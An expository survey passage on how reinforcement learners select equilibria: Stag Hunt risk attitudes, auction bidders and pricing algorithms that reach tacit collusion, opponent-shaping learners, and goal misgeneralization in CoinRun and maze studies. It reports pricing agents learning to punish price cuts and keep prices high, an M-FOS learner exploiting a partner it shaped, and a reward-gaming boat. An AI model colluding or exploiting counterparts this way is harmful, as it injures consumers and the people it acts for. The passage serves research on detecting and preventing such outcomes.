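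Its risk-sensitivity parameter $\beta$ is positive for risk-seeking learners. Under the standard entropic formula, a learner values a gamble at $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta u}]$, so a positive $\beta$ gives extra weight to high payoffs. The first action becomes the better reply to a partner who chooses by coin toss once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.28.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar effect in a spatial Stag Hunt. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt and earned about 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse earned about 20. When the researchers disturbed the partner's behaviour, the hunters lost much of their return and the risk-averse agents lost little. A designer who expects unreliable partners might reasonably prefer the equilibrium with the lower payoff.

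The learning rate can also change the size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with memory, *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) proves that, for a middle range of discount factors, grim trigger's basin covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the possible starting points. For some payoffs, if agents are patient and rarely explore, this basin is larger when they adjust their estimates gradually than when they replace them completely at each update.

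Other methods change when agents explore. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) proposes learners that compare their rewards with an aspiration level, because simple reinforcement learners that occasionally act at random can end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) have agents regularly test their beliefs about the other players. An agent replaces a belief that fails the test. It may also try a new belief when its current one passes, but this is less likely the more it expects to earn.

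In the long run, the worst-off player is the most likely to disturb an equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that learning therefore selects approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible, provided the settings are suitable and every player uses the same exploration rule. In the Stag Hunt, learning would then favour joint hunting, which gives the worst-off player 2 instead of 1, even when the penalty for being gored is large enough to make foraging risk-dominant. This preference for outcomes that are good for every player is less welcome when the players are competing firms, because the best outcome for all of them is a high price.

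## When learners do not settle on the one-round equilibrium

Theory allows two outcomes in the Stag Hunt, but it almost fixes the price in an auction between two identical bidders. Each does best to bid just above the other until the price is close to the item's value. Yet learners that repeat such an auction a million times can end up paying about a quarter of that price, depending on the payment rule and how they learn.

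### Two auctions with the same equilibrium

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learners bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. A bid could be any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, and a coin toss settled ties. The winner paid its own bid in the first-price format and the loser's bid in the second-price format. Each learner kept one estimate per bid, kept no record of earlier auctions, and received only its own payoff as feedback.

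If both bidders bid $b$ in a single first-price auction, each has an expected payoff of $(1-b)/2$. A bidder who raises its bid by one step wins for certain and earns $0.95-b$. Raising the bid is more profitable whenever $b$ is below 0.90, so bids should rise to the top of the range. Banchio and Skrzypacz say that both bidding 0.95 is the only equilibrium in both formats. Both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium of the first-price auction, since a bidder who moves to 0.95 still expects 0.05, but this hardly changes the prediction.

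The researchers ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In second-price auctions, the bidders ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, they also nearly always ended at equal bids, but the bids varied widely between runs and the auctioneer's average revenue was only 0.24. Two bidders at 0.25 earn 0.375 each per auction, 15 times what they earn at 0.95. Economists call this outcome tacit collusion when bidders reach it without an agreement.

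The theory of repeated games doesn't explain the difference between the formats. If bidders could remember past rounds and punish deviations, a grim-trigger agreement to bid 0.05 would need a discount factor of at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price one. An agreement to take turns winning would need at least 0.63 and 0.03, respectively. Collusion should therefore be about as easy in the second-price auction under the first agreement, and much easier under the second. These learners also have no memory, so they can't carry out either agreement.

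### How the bids drift back down

The difference starts with what a bidder earns by outbidding a rival. Suppose the rival keeps bidding 0.30.

| Own bid | Average payoff, first-price | Average payoff, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the first-price auction, the winner learns to bid just one step above its rival. It has no reason to stay that close in the second-price auction, where every winning bid earns the same.

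The learners' discount factor is 0.99, so an estimate settles at about 100 times the average payoff. A typical cycle in the first-price auction then goes as follows:

1. Both bid 0.30, and both have an estimate of about 35 for that bid.
2. One bidder tries 0.35 at random and wins. After enough such trials, its estimate for 0.35 overtakes the one for 0.30, and it switches.
3. The other bidder now loses every auction at 0.30. Its estimate for that bid falls slowly, by 0.05 per cent per loss, until some other bid looks better. If it happens to move to 0.35, both win half the time again.
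4. At 0.35 each, both earn 0.325 on average, so their estimates for 0.35 head towards 32.5. The bidder that moved first still has an estimate of about 35 for 0.30, because it hasn't used that bid since both were earning 0.35 with it. It goes back to 0.30.
5. If the other bidder also tries the lower bid at about that time, both earn 0.35 again and their estimates recover. If it doesn't, the one that went back loses and has to search again.

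The old estimate in step 4 is wrong when the rival is at 0.35, because 0.30 then earns nothing. The error helps the learners because the estimate matches what both would earn if they moved together.

Bidders in the second-price auction have the same incentive to raise their bids as first-price bidders, but no incentive to lower them. When both bid 0.95 and one tries a lower bid, the other loses nothing by keeping its bid at 0.95. A first-price bidder in that position gains by lowering its own bid to one step above its rival's new bid.

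Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. Bidding high is a dominant strategy only in the second-price auction, so a special effect of dominance would have vanished as soon as the winner's own bid affected the price. Instead, when they made the winner pay a mixture of the two bids, competitive outcomes became gradually rarer as the weight on the winner's own bid grew. They also restricted exploration to neighbouring bids, in case first-price bidders were missing their narrower range of profitable bids, but the results barely changed. When both bidders started at 0.40 and explored enough, second-price bidders still climbed to 0.95 and first-price bidders stayed low.

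Their direct test of the downward push is less convincing. They added a rule that sometimes made bidders choose the lowest bid that looked nearly as good as the current best, and second-price bids fell too. This shows that such a push is enough to lower bids, but the result was almost certain because the rule itself favours low bids.

The bidders don't get down to 0.05 because it is hard to find. A bid of 0.05 almost never wins against a rival that is still bidding at random, so the bidders' estimate of its value drops early. When the researchers added useless bids between −0.3 and 0, a bid of 0.05 beat a random rival nearly 30 per cent of the time, and bidders coordinated on it more often.

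Fading exploration does not fully explain the low bids either. In the main experiments, the chance of a random bid started at 2.5 per cent and fell so fast that each bidder made only about 125 random bids in a million auctions. High starting estimates also made each bidder try every bid early on. To test the effect of fading, the researchers ran 100 million auctions with a constant exploration rate of 0.1 per cent. Second-price bidders bid 0.95 most of the time. First-price bidders never settled and moved among several pairs of low, equal bids.

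### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested the effect of this information. A bidder that knows its rival's bid can work out what each of its 19 possible bids would have earned and update all 19 estimates after every auction, which is called synchronous updating. The original learners updated asynchronously, changing only the estimate for the bid they had made.

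Synchronous updating removes step 4 of the cycle. Once both bidders are at 0.35, each auction lowers their estimates for 0.30, which would have earned 0, and raises their estimates for 0.40, which would have earned 0.60. Bids climb one step at a time until they reach 0.90, where another step up would no longer increase a bidder's earnings. Occasionally both bidders experiment with lower bids at the same time and their bids fall, but the climb soon starts again.

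Revealing the rival's bid is a rule change because it alters what the players observe. This change alone would not have affected these learners, because their strategies and updates did not use the information. The experiment also changed the learning method, and the two changes worked together. The same information might have the opposite effect on a different learner. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that a bidder that remembers recent bids could use it to detect and punish a rival who breaks a collusive pattern.

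### How general is the effect?

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids, but found that two Q-learners didn't always collude under other learning and exploration settings. Collusion also disappeared when a Q-learner faced a different kind of learner, such as Exp3, which keeps a probability for every bid and corrects its estimates for how rarely it tries each one.

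Rawat (2026) challenges the result more broadly in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*. The study uses factorial experiments, which vary many settings at once and estimate the average effect of each. The bidders are Q-learners, contextual bandits and budget-pacing programs. Contextual bandits estimate only the immediate payoff of each bid, given what they currently observe. Budget-pacing programs scale their bids up or down to spend a fixed budget at an even rate, as many advertisers' software does.

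| Bidders | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners, value always 1 | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% |
| Q-learners, values vary | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% |
| Contextual bandits (LinUCB) | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% |
| Contextual bandits (Thompson sampling) | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% |
| Budget pacing, feedback controller | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% |

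The payment rule made no significant difference in the top row, which comes closest to Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment. Both studies use independent Q-learners, repeated sealed-bid auctions and a constant value of 1. But Rawat's 1,024 runs also varied the number of bidders, the discount factor, the minimum price, how bidders explored and whether they remembered the last winning bid. Only one run in eight had two bidders, a high discount factor and asynchronous updating, as Banchio and Skrzypacz's main experiment did.

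For that combination, a rough calculation from Rawat's coefficients puts first-price revenue about 0.02 below second-price revenue, averaged over the remaining settings. That difference is within the statistical error, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a gap of 0.71. The calculation assumes, as Rawat's statistical model does, that settings interact only in pairs. If collusion requires a specific combination of four or five settings, the factorial averages would largely hide it.

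Two other differences could matter just as much. First, Rawat's learners explored far more. In half of the runs, each learner's chance of bidding at random fell from 100 to 1 per cent over the first nine tenths of the 100,000 auctions and was zero for the last tenth. That adds up to tens of thousands of random bids. Second, Rawat let bidders bid their full value of 1, which Banchio and Skrzypacz deliberately ruled out. With that bid available, the second-price auction has equilibria in which one bidder bids 1 and the other bids anything, even 0, so equilibrium theory no longer guarantees high second-price revenue.

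The studies disagree about the effect of synchronous updating. It restored competition in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, but in Rawat's constant-value experiment, synchronous learners produced less revenue on average than asynchronous ones in both auction formats. So the low bids in the original experiment are real and have a plausible mechanism, but they don't justify a general claim that first-price auctions make learners collude.

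#### Why the number of bidders matters

Among the learners without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any other setting. For Q-learners with constant values, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 per cent of the average. In the other three experiments, it raised revenue by 21 to 57 per cent.

When bidders' values vary, equilibrium theory predicts a large increase in revenue from two bidders to four, because the second-highest of four values tends to be higher than the lower of two. If values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, expected revenue with $n$ bidders is $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which rises from 0.33 to 0.60. When every bidder's value is 1, theory predicts almost no increase in a first-price auction, since even two bidders should bid at least 0.8. The 21 per cent increase in that case is stronger evidence that learners compete harder when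 there are more of them.

#### Why budgets reverse the result

Under budget pacing, the size of the budget mattered most, and first-price auctions brought in more revenue. Rawat treats the programs as black boxes and doesn't explain the reversal, but their bidding formulas suggest a reason. One type, called a utility-maximiser, bids

$$b=\frac{v}{1+\mu}$$

where $v$ is its value for the item and $\mu$ is a number that falls whenever it is spending too slowly. With an ample budget, $\mu$ shrinks towards zero and the program bids nearly its full value. In a first-price auction it then pays nearly its full value and gains almost nothing, whereas in a second-price auction it pays only the next-highest bid. A learner that looked for the most profitable bid would have lowered its first-price bids.

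The other type, a value-maximiser, tries to win as much value as it can within its budget, regardless of what it pays. It bids $v/\mu$, which can exceed its value, so it tends to spend its budget in either format. Rawat's coefficients fit this account. First-price auctions raised revenue by about 17 per cent of the average when the bidders were utility-maximisers, and by almost nothing when they were value-maximisers.

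The reversal therefore comes from differences in the bidders' rules, in how they adjust their bids and, for the value-maximisers, in their objective. Bichler and colleagues show that changing the reward function alone can produce low bids without collusion. They study bidders who maximise return on investment, $(v-p)/p$, where $v$ is the bidder's value and $p$ is the price paid. With two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a minimum price of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25 in the first-price equilibrium. A bidder maximising ordinary profit would bid 0.50. An observer who assumed that the bidders were maximising profit might mistake the lower bid for collusion.

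### Prices that learners defend

Bidders collude to keep prices low, while sellers collude to keep them high. The best-known experiment on sellers, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), gave its Q-learners the memory that Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders lacked. Two firms make similar products at a unit cost of 1 and set their prices simultaneously in each period. A firm that raises its price loses some but not all of its customers. In the baseline game, the one-round equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92.

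Each firm chose from 15 prices and could see both firms' prices from the period before. Each learner therefore kept 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of the 225 possible situations. The firms usually ended up with prices well above the equilibrium and earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

Memory and patience make such prices possible in theory. Per period, a firm earns about 0.338 if both charge 1.92, 0.223 in the one-round equilibrium, and 0.412 if it undercuts a rival at 1.92 as profitably as it can. The grim-trigger formula given earlier then requires a discount factor of at least

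$$\frac{0.412-0.338}{0.412-0.223}\approx0.39$$

and the learners' was 0.95. That shows only that punishment could have sustained the high prices. To find out whether it did, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, and then let both firms follow their learned strategies. The rival responded with a price cut of its own. Over the next few periods both firms gradually raised their prices again, and the firm that had cut first usually ended up with less profit than if it had kept its price high.

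A firm that had never discovered price-cutting would have no reason to punish a forced price cut and then return to high prices. Accidents wouldn't regularly produce this pattern, although a single reaction could be an accident, because a forced cut takes the learners into situations they have rarely met, where their estimates may be poor.

#### High prices without punishment

Rawat's literature review credits Calvano and colleagues with distinguishing, in 2023, between genuine and spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine when learned rewards and punishments keep prices high, and spurious when the learners haven't explored enough to find out that a lower price would be more profitable. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders have no memory, so they can't punish a rival, which puts their collusion in the spurious category. Unlike the learners in that definition, though, they repeatedly find the profitable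 bid but fail to keep their estimates up to date while the rival adjusts.

Douglas and colleagues (2024), whose work Rawat also reviews, give clearer theoretical evidence on exploration. They prove that simple bandit learners that choose without randomness always end up colluding in the repeated games studied, while persistent random exploration prevents collusion, even if each learner sees only its own payoffs. Since the collusion disappears when the learners keep experimenting, punishment can't be its cause.

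Prices can also come close to the monopoly level without either firm threatening the other or failing to learn. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) find that this can happen when one firm uses a no-regret algorithm and its rival simply maximises its own revenue against that algorithm. In the long run, a no-regret algorithm does at least as well as the best single price would have done.

#### Faster learning and longer memory

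One objection to the pricing experiments is that the learners are too slow to matter in practice. Calvano and colleagues' firms needed about a million periods to learn, which is more than a century if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, attributes this to how Q-learning works. A learner has to visit each of its 3,375 estimates many times, and it can't learn to collude while its rival is still choosing prices at random, because a random rival doesn't punish price cuts.

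Frick instead used soft actor-critic learners, which represent strategies and estimates with neural networks. After trying one price, they revise their estimates for similar prices too, and they explore most where they are least certain. Some pairs reached collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. That is closer to the timescale in an earlier study that Frick cites, in which German petrol stations' margins rose over a couple of years after nearby competitors had adopted pricing software.

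In 36 per cent of cases, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. (Frick counts these cases as simulations in one passage and as tested price cuts in another.) Where punishment didn't support the high prices, a firm could typically gain only a few hundredths of a per cent by cutting. Those pairs of strategies were therefore very close to mutual best replies, at least against single-period deviations, and a learner would find it hard to detect such a small gain.

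Wang and Wu study learners that test their beliefs about each other, and prove that collusion can be the only lasting outcome in repeated Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. If the firms are patient, remember enough past periods and observe each other accurately enough, then under suitable learning settings every outcome that persists gives each firm more than its one-round equilibrium profit. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Lengthening the memory never lowers the payoff that the worst-off firm expects from the selected outcome.

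This happens because these learners explore more when they earn less, so they disturb competitive outcomes more often than collusive ones. The proof gives no reason to expect the same outcome from Q-learners, which explore at the same rate whatever they earn.

### A proof for win-stay, lose-shift

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learners that remember only the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, the forgiving strategy described earlier. A player using this strategy cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones.

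The result holds only when the learners are patient, explore little, and start with high enough estimates for cooperating. It also requires self-play, in which one set of estimates controls both players.

In the simplest case, the learners do not explore. One example uses the standard payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9, and initial value estimates that are slightly higher for defecting than for cooperating in every situation.

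1. Both players defect and earn 1 per round. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the estimate for cooperating there started above 10, cooperating eventually looks better.
2. Both players then cooperate after mutual defection, but still defect after mutual cooperation. They alternate between payoffs of 3 and 1, and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks towards (1 + 0.9 × 3)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 19.5.
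3. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 19.5, it now becomes the higher one. Both players keep cooperating, and the estimate climbs towards 30.

The players never made different moves, so they would still defect after a round in which their moves differed, and the result is win-stay, lose-shift. If their starting estimates for cooperating had been 5, the same learners would have defected forever.

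Once the players explore, the strategy also has to withstand a lone defection. By the same comparison as in the donation game, cooperating is better than defecting once if

$$\gamma>\frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

With the standard payoffs this threshold is 1/2, higher than the 1/3 for grim trigger because the punishment lasts only one round.

This argument relies heavily on self-play. In step 1, both players start cooperating in the same round because they share their estimates. If two separate learners reached that point at different times, the one that cooperated first would get 0 and might go back to defecting. Simulations such as those Zheng and colleagues describe suggest that sharing isn't necessary, but the proof doesn't cover separate learners.

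### Learners that shape their partners

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also shows how much the learning method can affect what agents do when the rules and rewards stay fixed. Opponent-shaping learners, like the corrected policy-gradient learners in the Stag Hunt, take into account how their own behaviour affects what their partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, called LOLA.

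Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two players' expected returns and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the parameters of their strategies. An independent policy-gradient learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA learner expects its partner to take a learning step of size $\eta$, and considers

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

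To a first approximation, this adds a correction to the usual update. The correction is the effect of the player's strategy on the partner's next step, multiplied by the effect of that step on the player's own return.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 3. If the game lasts one round, the partner gains 1 point by defecting whatever the player does, so the player can't influence what the partner learns, and the correction is zero.

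Now let the game repeat. Suppose that the player cooperates with probability $k$ after the partner has cooperated and never after it has defected, while the partner cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Their average payoffs are

$$V_1=1-ky+3y,\qquad V_2=1-y+3ky$$

An independent learner reduces $k$ because each unit of $k$ lowers its payoff by $y$. But the partner gains from cooperating only if $k$ is above 1/3, so it learns to defect when $k$ falls below that. LOLA adds a correction of $3\eta(3-k)$ to the slope in $k$. With $k$ and $y$ both at 0.5 and $\eta$ at 0.1, the correction is 0.75 and the direct loss is 0.5. The LOLA learner therefore raises $k$ and becomes more willing to reciprocate cooperation.

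Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents received −1 if they both cooperated and −2 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received −3. Independent learners ended with about −2 per round. Agents trained with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) got close to −1, usually by copying the partner's last move.

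LOLA accounts for only the next step or so of its partner's learning, and it needs a model of how that partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats a whole training run as one long game. Each move in the long game is a choice of strategy for the next stretch of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the reward is the return from that stretch. An ordinary reinforcement learner can then learn by trial and error how its choices affect the partner's learning.

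Two M-FOS learners cooperated. Against an independent learner, M-FOS did better than it would have under mutual cooperation, by teaching the partner to cooperate while exploiting it part of the time. Shaping therefore does not guarantee a fair outcome. LOLA's result may also depend on all the learners using the method, since an independent learner facing a shaper changes only in response to the incentives the shaper sets.

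### Which premise fails

The argument that learners reach an equilibrium assumes that their behaviour settles, that they know what their alternatives would earn, and that the designer has analysed the game they are playing. Which assumption fails depends on the case.

| Case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| First-price bidders that keep exploring | They never settle |
| First-price bidders whose exploration fades | They settle without knowing that a slightly higher bid would now earn more |
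| Sellers with too little exploration | They don't know that a lower price would pay |
| Sellers that punish price cuts, and win-stay, lose-shift players | The designer analysed one round, but they play many and remember |
| Bidders that maximise return on investment | The designer analysed the wrong reward |
| M-FOS against an independent learner | M-FOS gives up a gain against the partner's present strategy because of what the partner would learn |

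A designer can distinguish several of these cases by freezing all but one agent's strategy and training a new best reply to the frozen ones. Suppose two first-price bidders have both stopped at 0.25. If one is frozen, the other can raise its average payoff from 0.375 to 0.70 by bidding 0.30, so they weren't at an equilibrium. But a new learner facing a frozen seller that effectively punishes price cuts gains nothing overall by cutting its price, so the high price is part of an equilibrium of the repeated game.

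The test can mislead when one of the players is a shaper. Freezing the partner may reveal a better reply, such as exploiting the partner in every round. But a shaper that switched to that reply in real play would soon lose the gain, because a partner that is still learning would stop cooperating.

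## What trained agents do when the rules change afterwards

Designers often train an agent on one set of levels, stop the learning, and then use the agent on other levels. The agent may stop earning reward there even if the reward function stays the same, because training can correct only the mistakes that the agent makes while it is still learning.

Suppose a corridor has nine squares, the agent starts in the middle, and a coin always lies at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earns 1 and ends play. After training, the agent walks right every time. If the designer then moves the coin to the left-hand end, the agent might go left to reach it or walk right as before. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training, so knowing the reward function isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

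### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

The argument behind this example has three premises:

- Training changes a strategy only through the courses of play that occur in training.
- Two reward functions that pay the same at every step of those courses of play produce the same training.
- The learner's own biases settle whatever the reward leaves open. These include its starting estimates, what it can observe, and which strategies it learns most easily.

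The first premise holds for Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, because each update uses only states the agent visited and rewards it received. Neural networks complicate this slightly because the same parameters control behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Training therefore also changes what the agent would do in places it has never been, but those changes still come from the games it played. A more serious objection is that the agent may keep learning after the rules change. If it keeps exploring and receiving rewards, it may find the coin in its new place, and the argument applies only until it does.

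The second premise requires the two reward functions to agree on bad play as well as good, since agents play badly early in training. They must also give rewards at the same moments. If "go right" gave 0.25 for each step to the right and subtracted 0.25 for each step to the left, walking to the end would still earn 1 in total, but the agent would get feedback sooner and learn differently. In most games, two reward functions agree only approximately, and the practical question is how much they must differ before training corrects the agent.

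The third premise leaves out chance and other sources of information. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward information there. The agent may also follow neither reward function and get stuck. "Bias" explains little if researchers can identify it only after seeing what the agent does.

An invented example shows how a bias can determine whether the agent keeps going right or follows the coin. Suppose the corridor agent receives two signals, one that is always 1 and one that is $c$ when the coin is to the right and $-c$ when it is to the left, where $c$ is the strength of the coin signal. The agent multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results, and uses a logistic function to convert the sum into a probability of stepping right. Both weights start at 0, and under the policy-gradient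 rule given earlier, each changes in proportion to its signal. In training the signals are always 1 and $c$, so when the first weight has reached $w$, the second has reached $cw$. The sum is then $w(1+c^2)$ in training and $w(1-c^2)$ when the coin is on the left.

| How strongly the coin registers, $c$ | Chance of stepping right in training | Chance of stepping right with the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
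| 0.5 | 99% | 94% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 6% |

All three agents learned from the same reward function and behaved identically in training. When the coin is moved, the first agent ignores it, the second wanders, and the third usually goes to it.

### The moved coin and the useless keys

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing whether agents can handle unfamiliar levels. A program generates each level, so the obstacles vary widely, but the character always starts on the far left and the coin is always on the far right.

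In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with a coin at the end. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike the boat that circled for targets, which scored highly on the reward it trained on, these agents scored poorly on theirs once the coin was moved.

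Placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to collect it in the test, and larger shares helped further. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on their behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread across only the rightmost fifth of the level could later collect them anywhere.

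The original agents might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

The agent's learning method trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The result was surprising because the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

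In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, an agent in a maze collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a training level with three keys and six chests, for example, every key would be useful, but in a test level with six keys and three chests, half the keys would be useless. The trained agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in their inventory.

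Rewarding keys differs from rewarding chests even in training, since an agent that collected keys but never opened a chest would receive no reward for chests. The agents still learned to collect more keys than they needed. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it gave more frequent signs of progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that giving even a little weight to a means as if it were an end can cause severe failures. This danger arises when an agent can't often reach highly rewarding states but can often reach useful states that give little reward themselves. Levels with few chests and many keys seem to fit that description.

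It takes some judgement to decide that an agent is pursuing a wrong goal rather than no goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be heading for some goal, or it may be a "device" that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, they calculated a probability of goal-seeking above 99.9 per cent for paths that led to the old goal position, and about 7 per cent for paths that mostly wandered at random. This was an easy test, because they generated the paths from simple rules instead of taking them from trained agents. Their definition also requires the agent to earn low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't formally define how low.

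### How much variety is enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study cases where most, but not all, training levels fail to separate the intended goal from a substitute. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best strategy for the substitute goal is also a best strategy for the intended one. In a distinguishing level, some best strategy for the substitute goal performs poorly on the intended one.

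Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a mouse looks for cheese that is in the corner of the maze in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that accepts any strategy within 0.02 of the best possible return can end with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a strategy that perfectly pursues a substitute goal can count as nearly optimal when the share of levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem shows that such a strategy exists, but not that a learner will find it.

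The researchers then varied the share of distinguishing levels in three gridworlds. With levels drawn at random, agents needed about 10 per cent to learn the intended goal in two of them, one where the cheese was usually in a corner and a version of keys and chests. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

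One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, meaning how much less the agent earns on a level than the best strategy would. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't. Replaying high-regret levels therefore trains the mouse more often on the levels where it goes wrong. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method, which edited levels and calculated their regret exactly, worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

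A designer usually has to estimate regret, which is harder. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by comparing the agent's latest return with the highest return it had achieved on that level. In keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate could fail to reveal their mistakes. The level-editing method then did worse than drawing levels at random. Regret-based training also needs a reward function that is correct in the rare levels, and a way to find or create those levels. By the working test at the start, choosing different levels changes the rules. The intended reward stays the same, but training now includes courses of play on which the two goals earn different amounts.

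Stopping training early can also leave an agent with the wrong goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. Its regret fell sharply between stages, while a measure of its strategy's complexity rose.

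Elliott and colleagues explain this with a theory that learners start with simple strategies and adopt more complex ones as the evidence for them grows. Their experiment supports the theory in one small gridworld and shows that an agent can go through a corner-seeking stage even when most of its training contradicts that goal. Longer training would help such an agent, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made only a slight difference in the game with the dish.

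Researchers can also inspect the strategy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees, which people can read as a series of simple tests, in a gridworld where the goal is always in the top-right corner during training. Before moving the goal, a designer could check whether the tree tests where the goal is.

### Predicting which goal an agent will follow

To predict what an agent will do in a new situation, a designer needs to know which features it learns most easily. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape.

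Shape usually mattered more in Brown and Young's much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents to find one object, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed every episode. Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on a single object and 96 on one object and then another. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes it had never seen.

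The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the agent was to choose the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training had never required consistent choices between two objects, so this is good evidence that agents don't just act randomly in unfamiliar situations.

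Agents retrained on a second object also kept favouring features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects did share a feature, agents learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent that already seeks crosses can find red crosses without learning much about red. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

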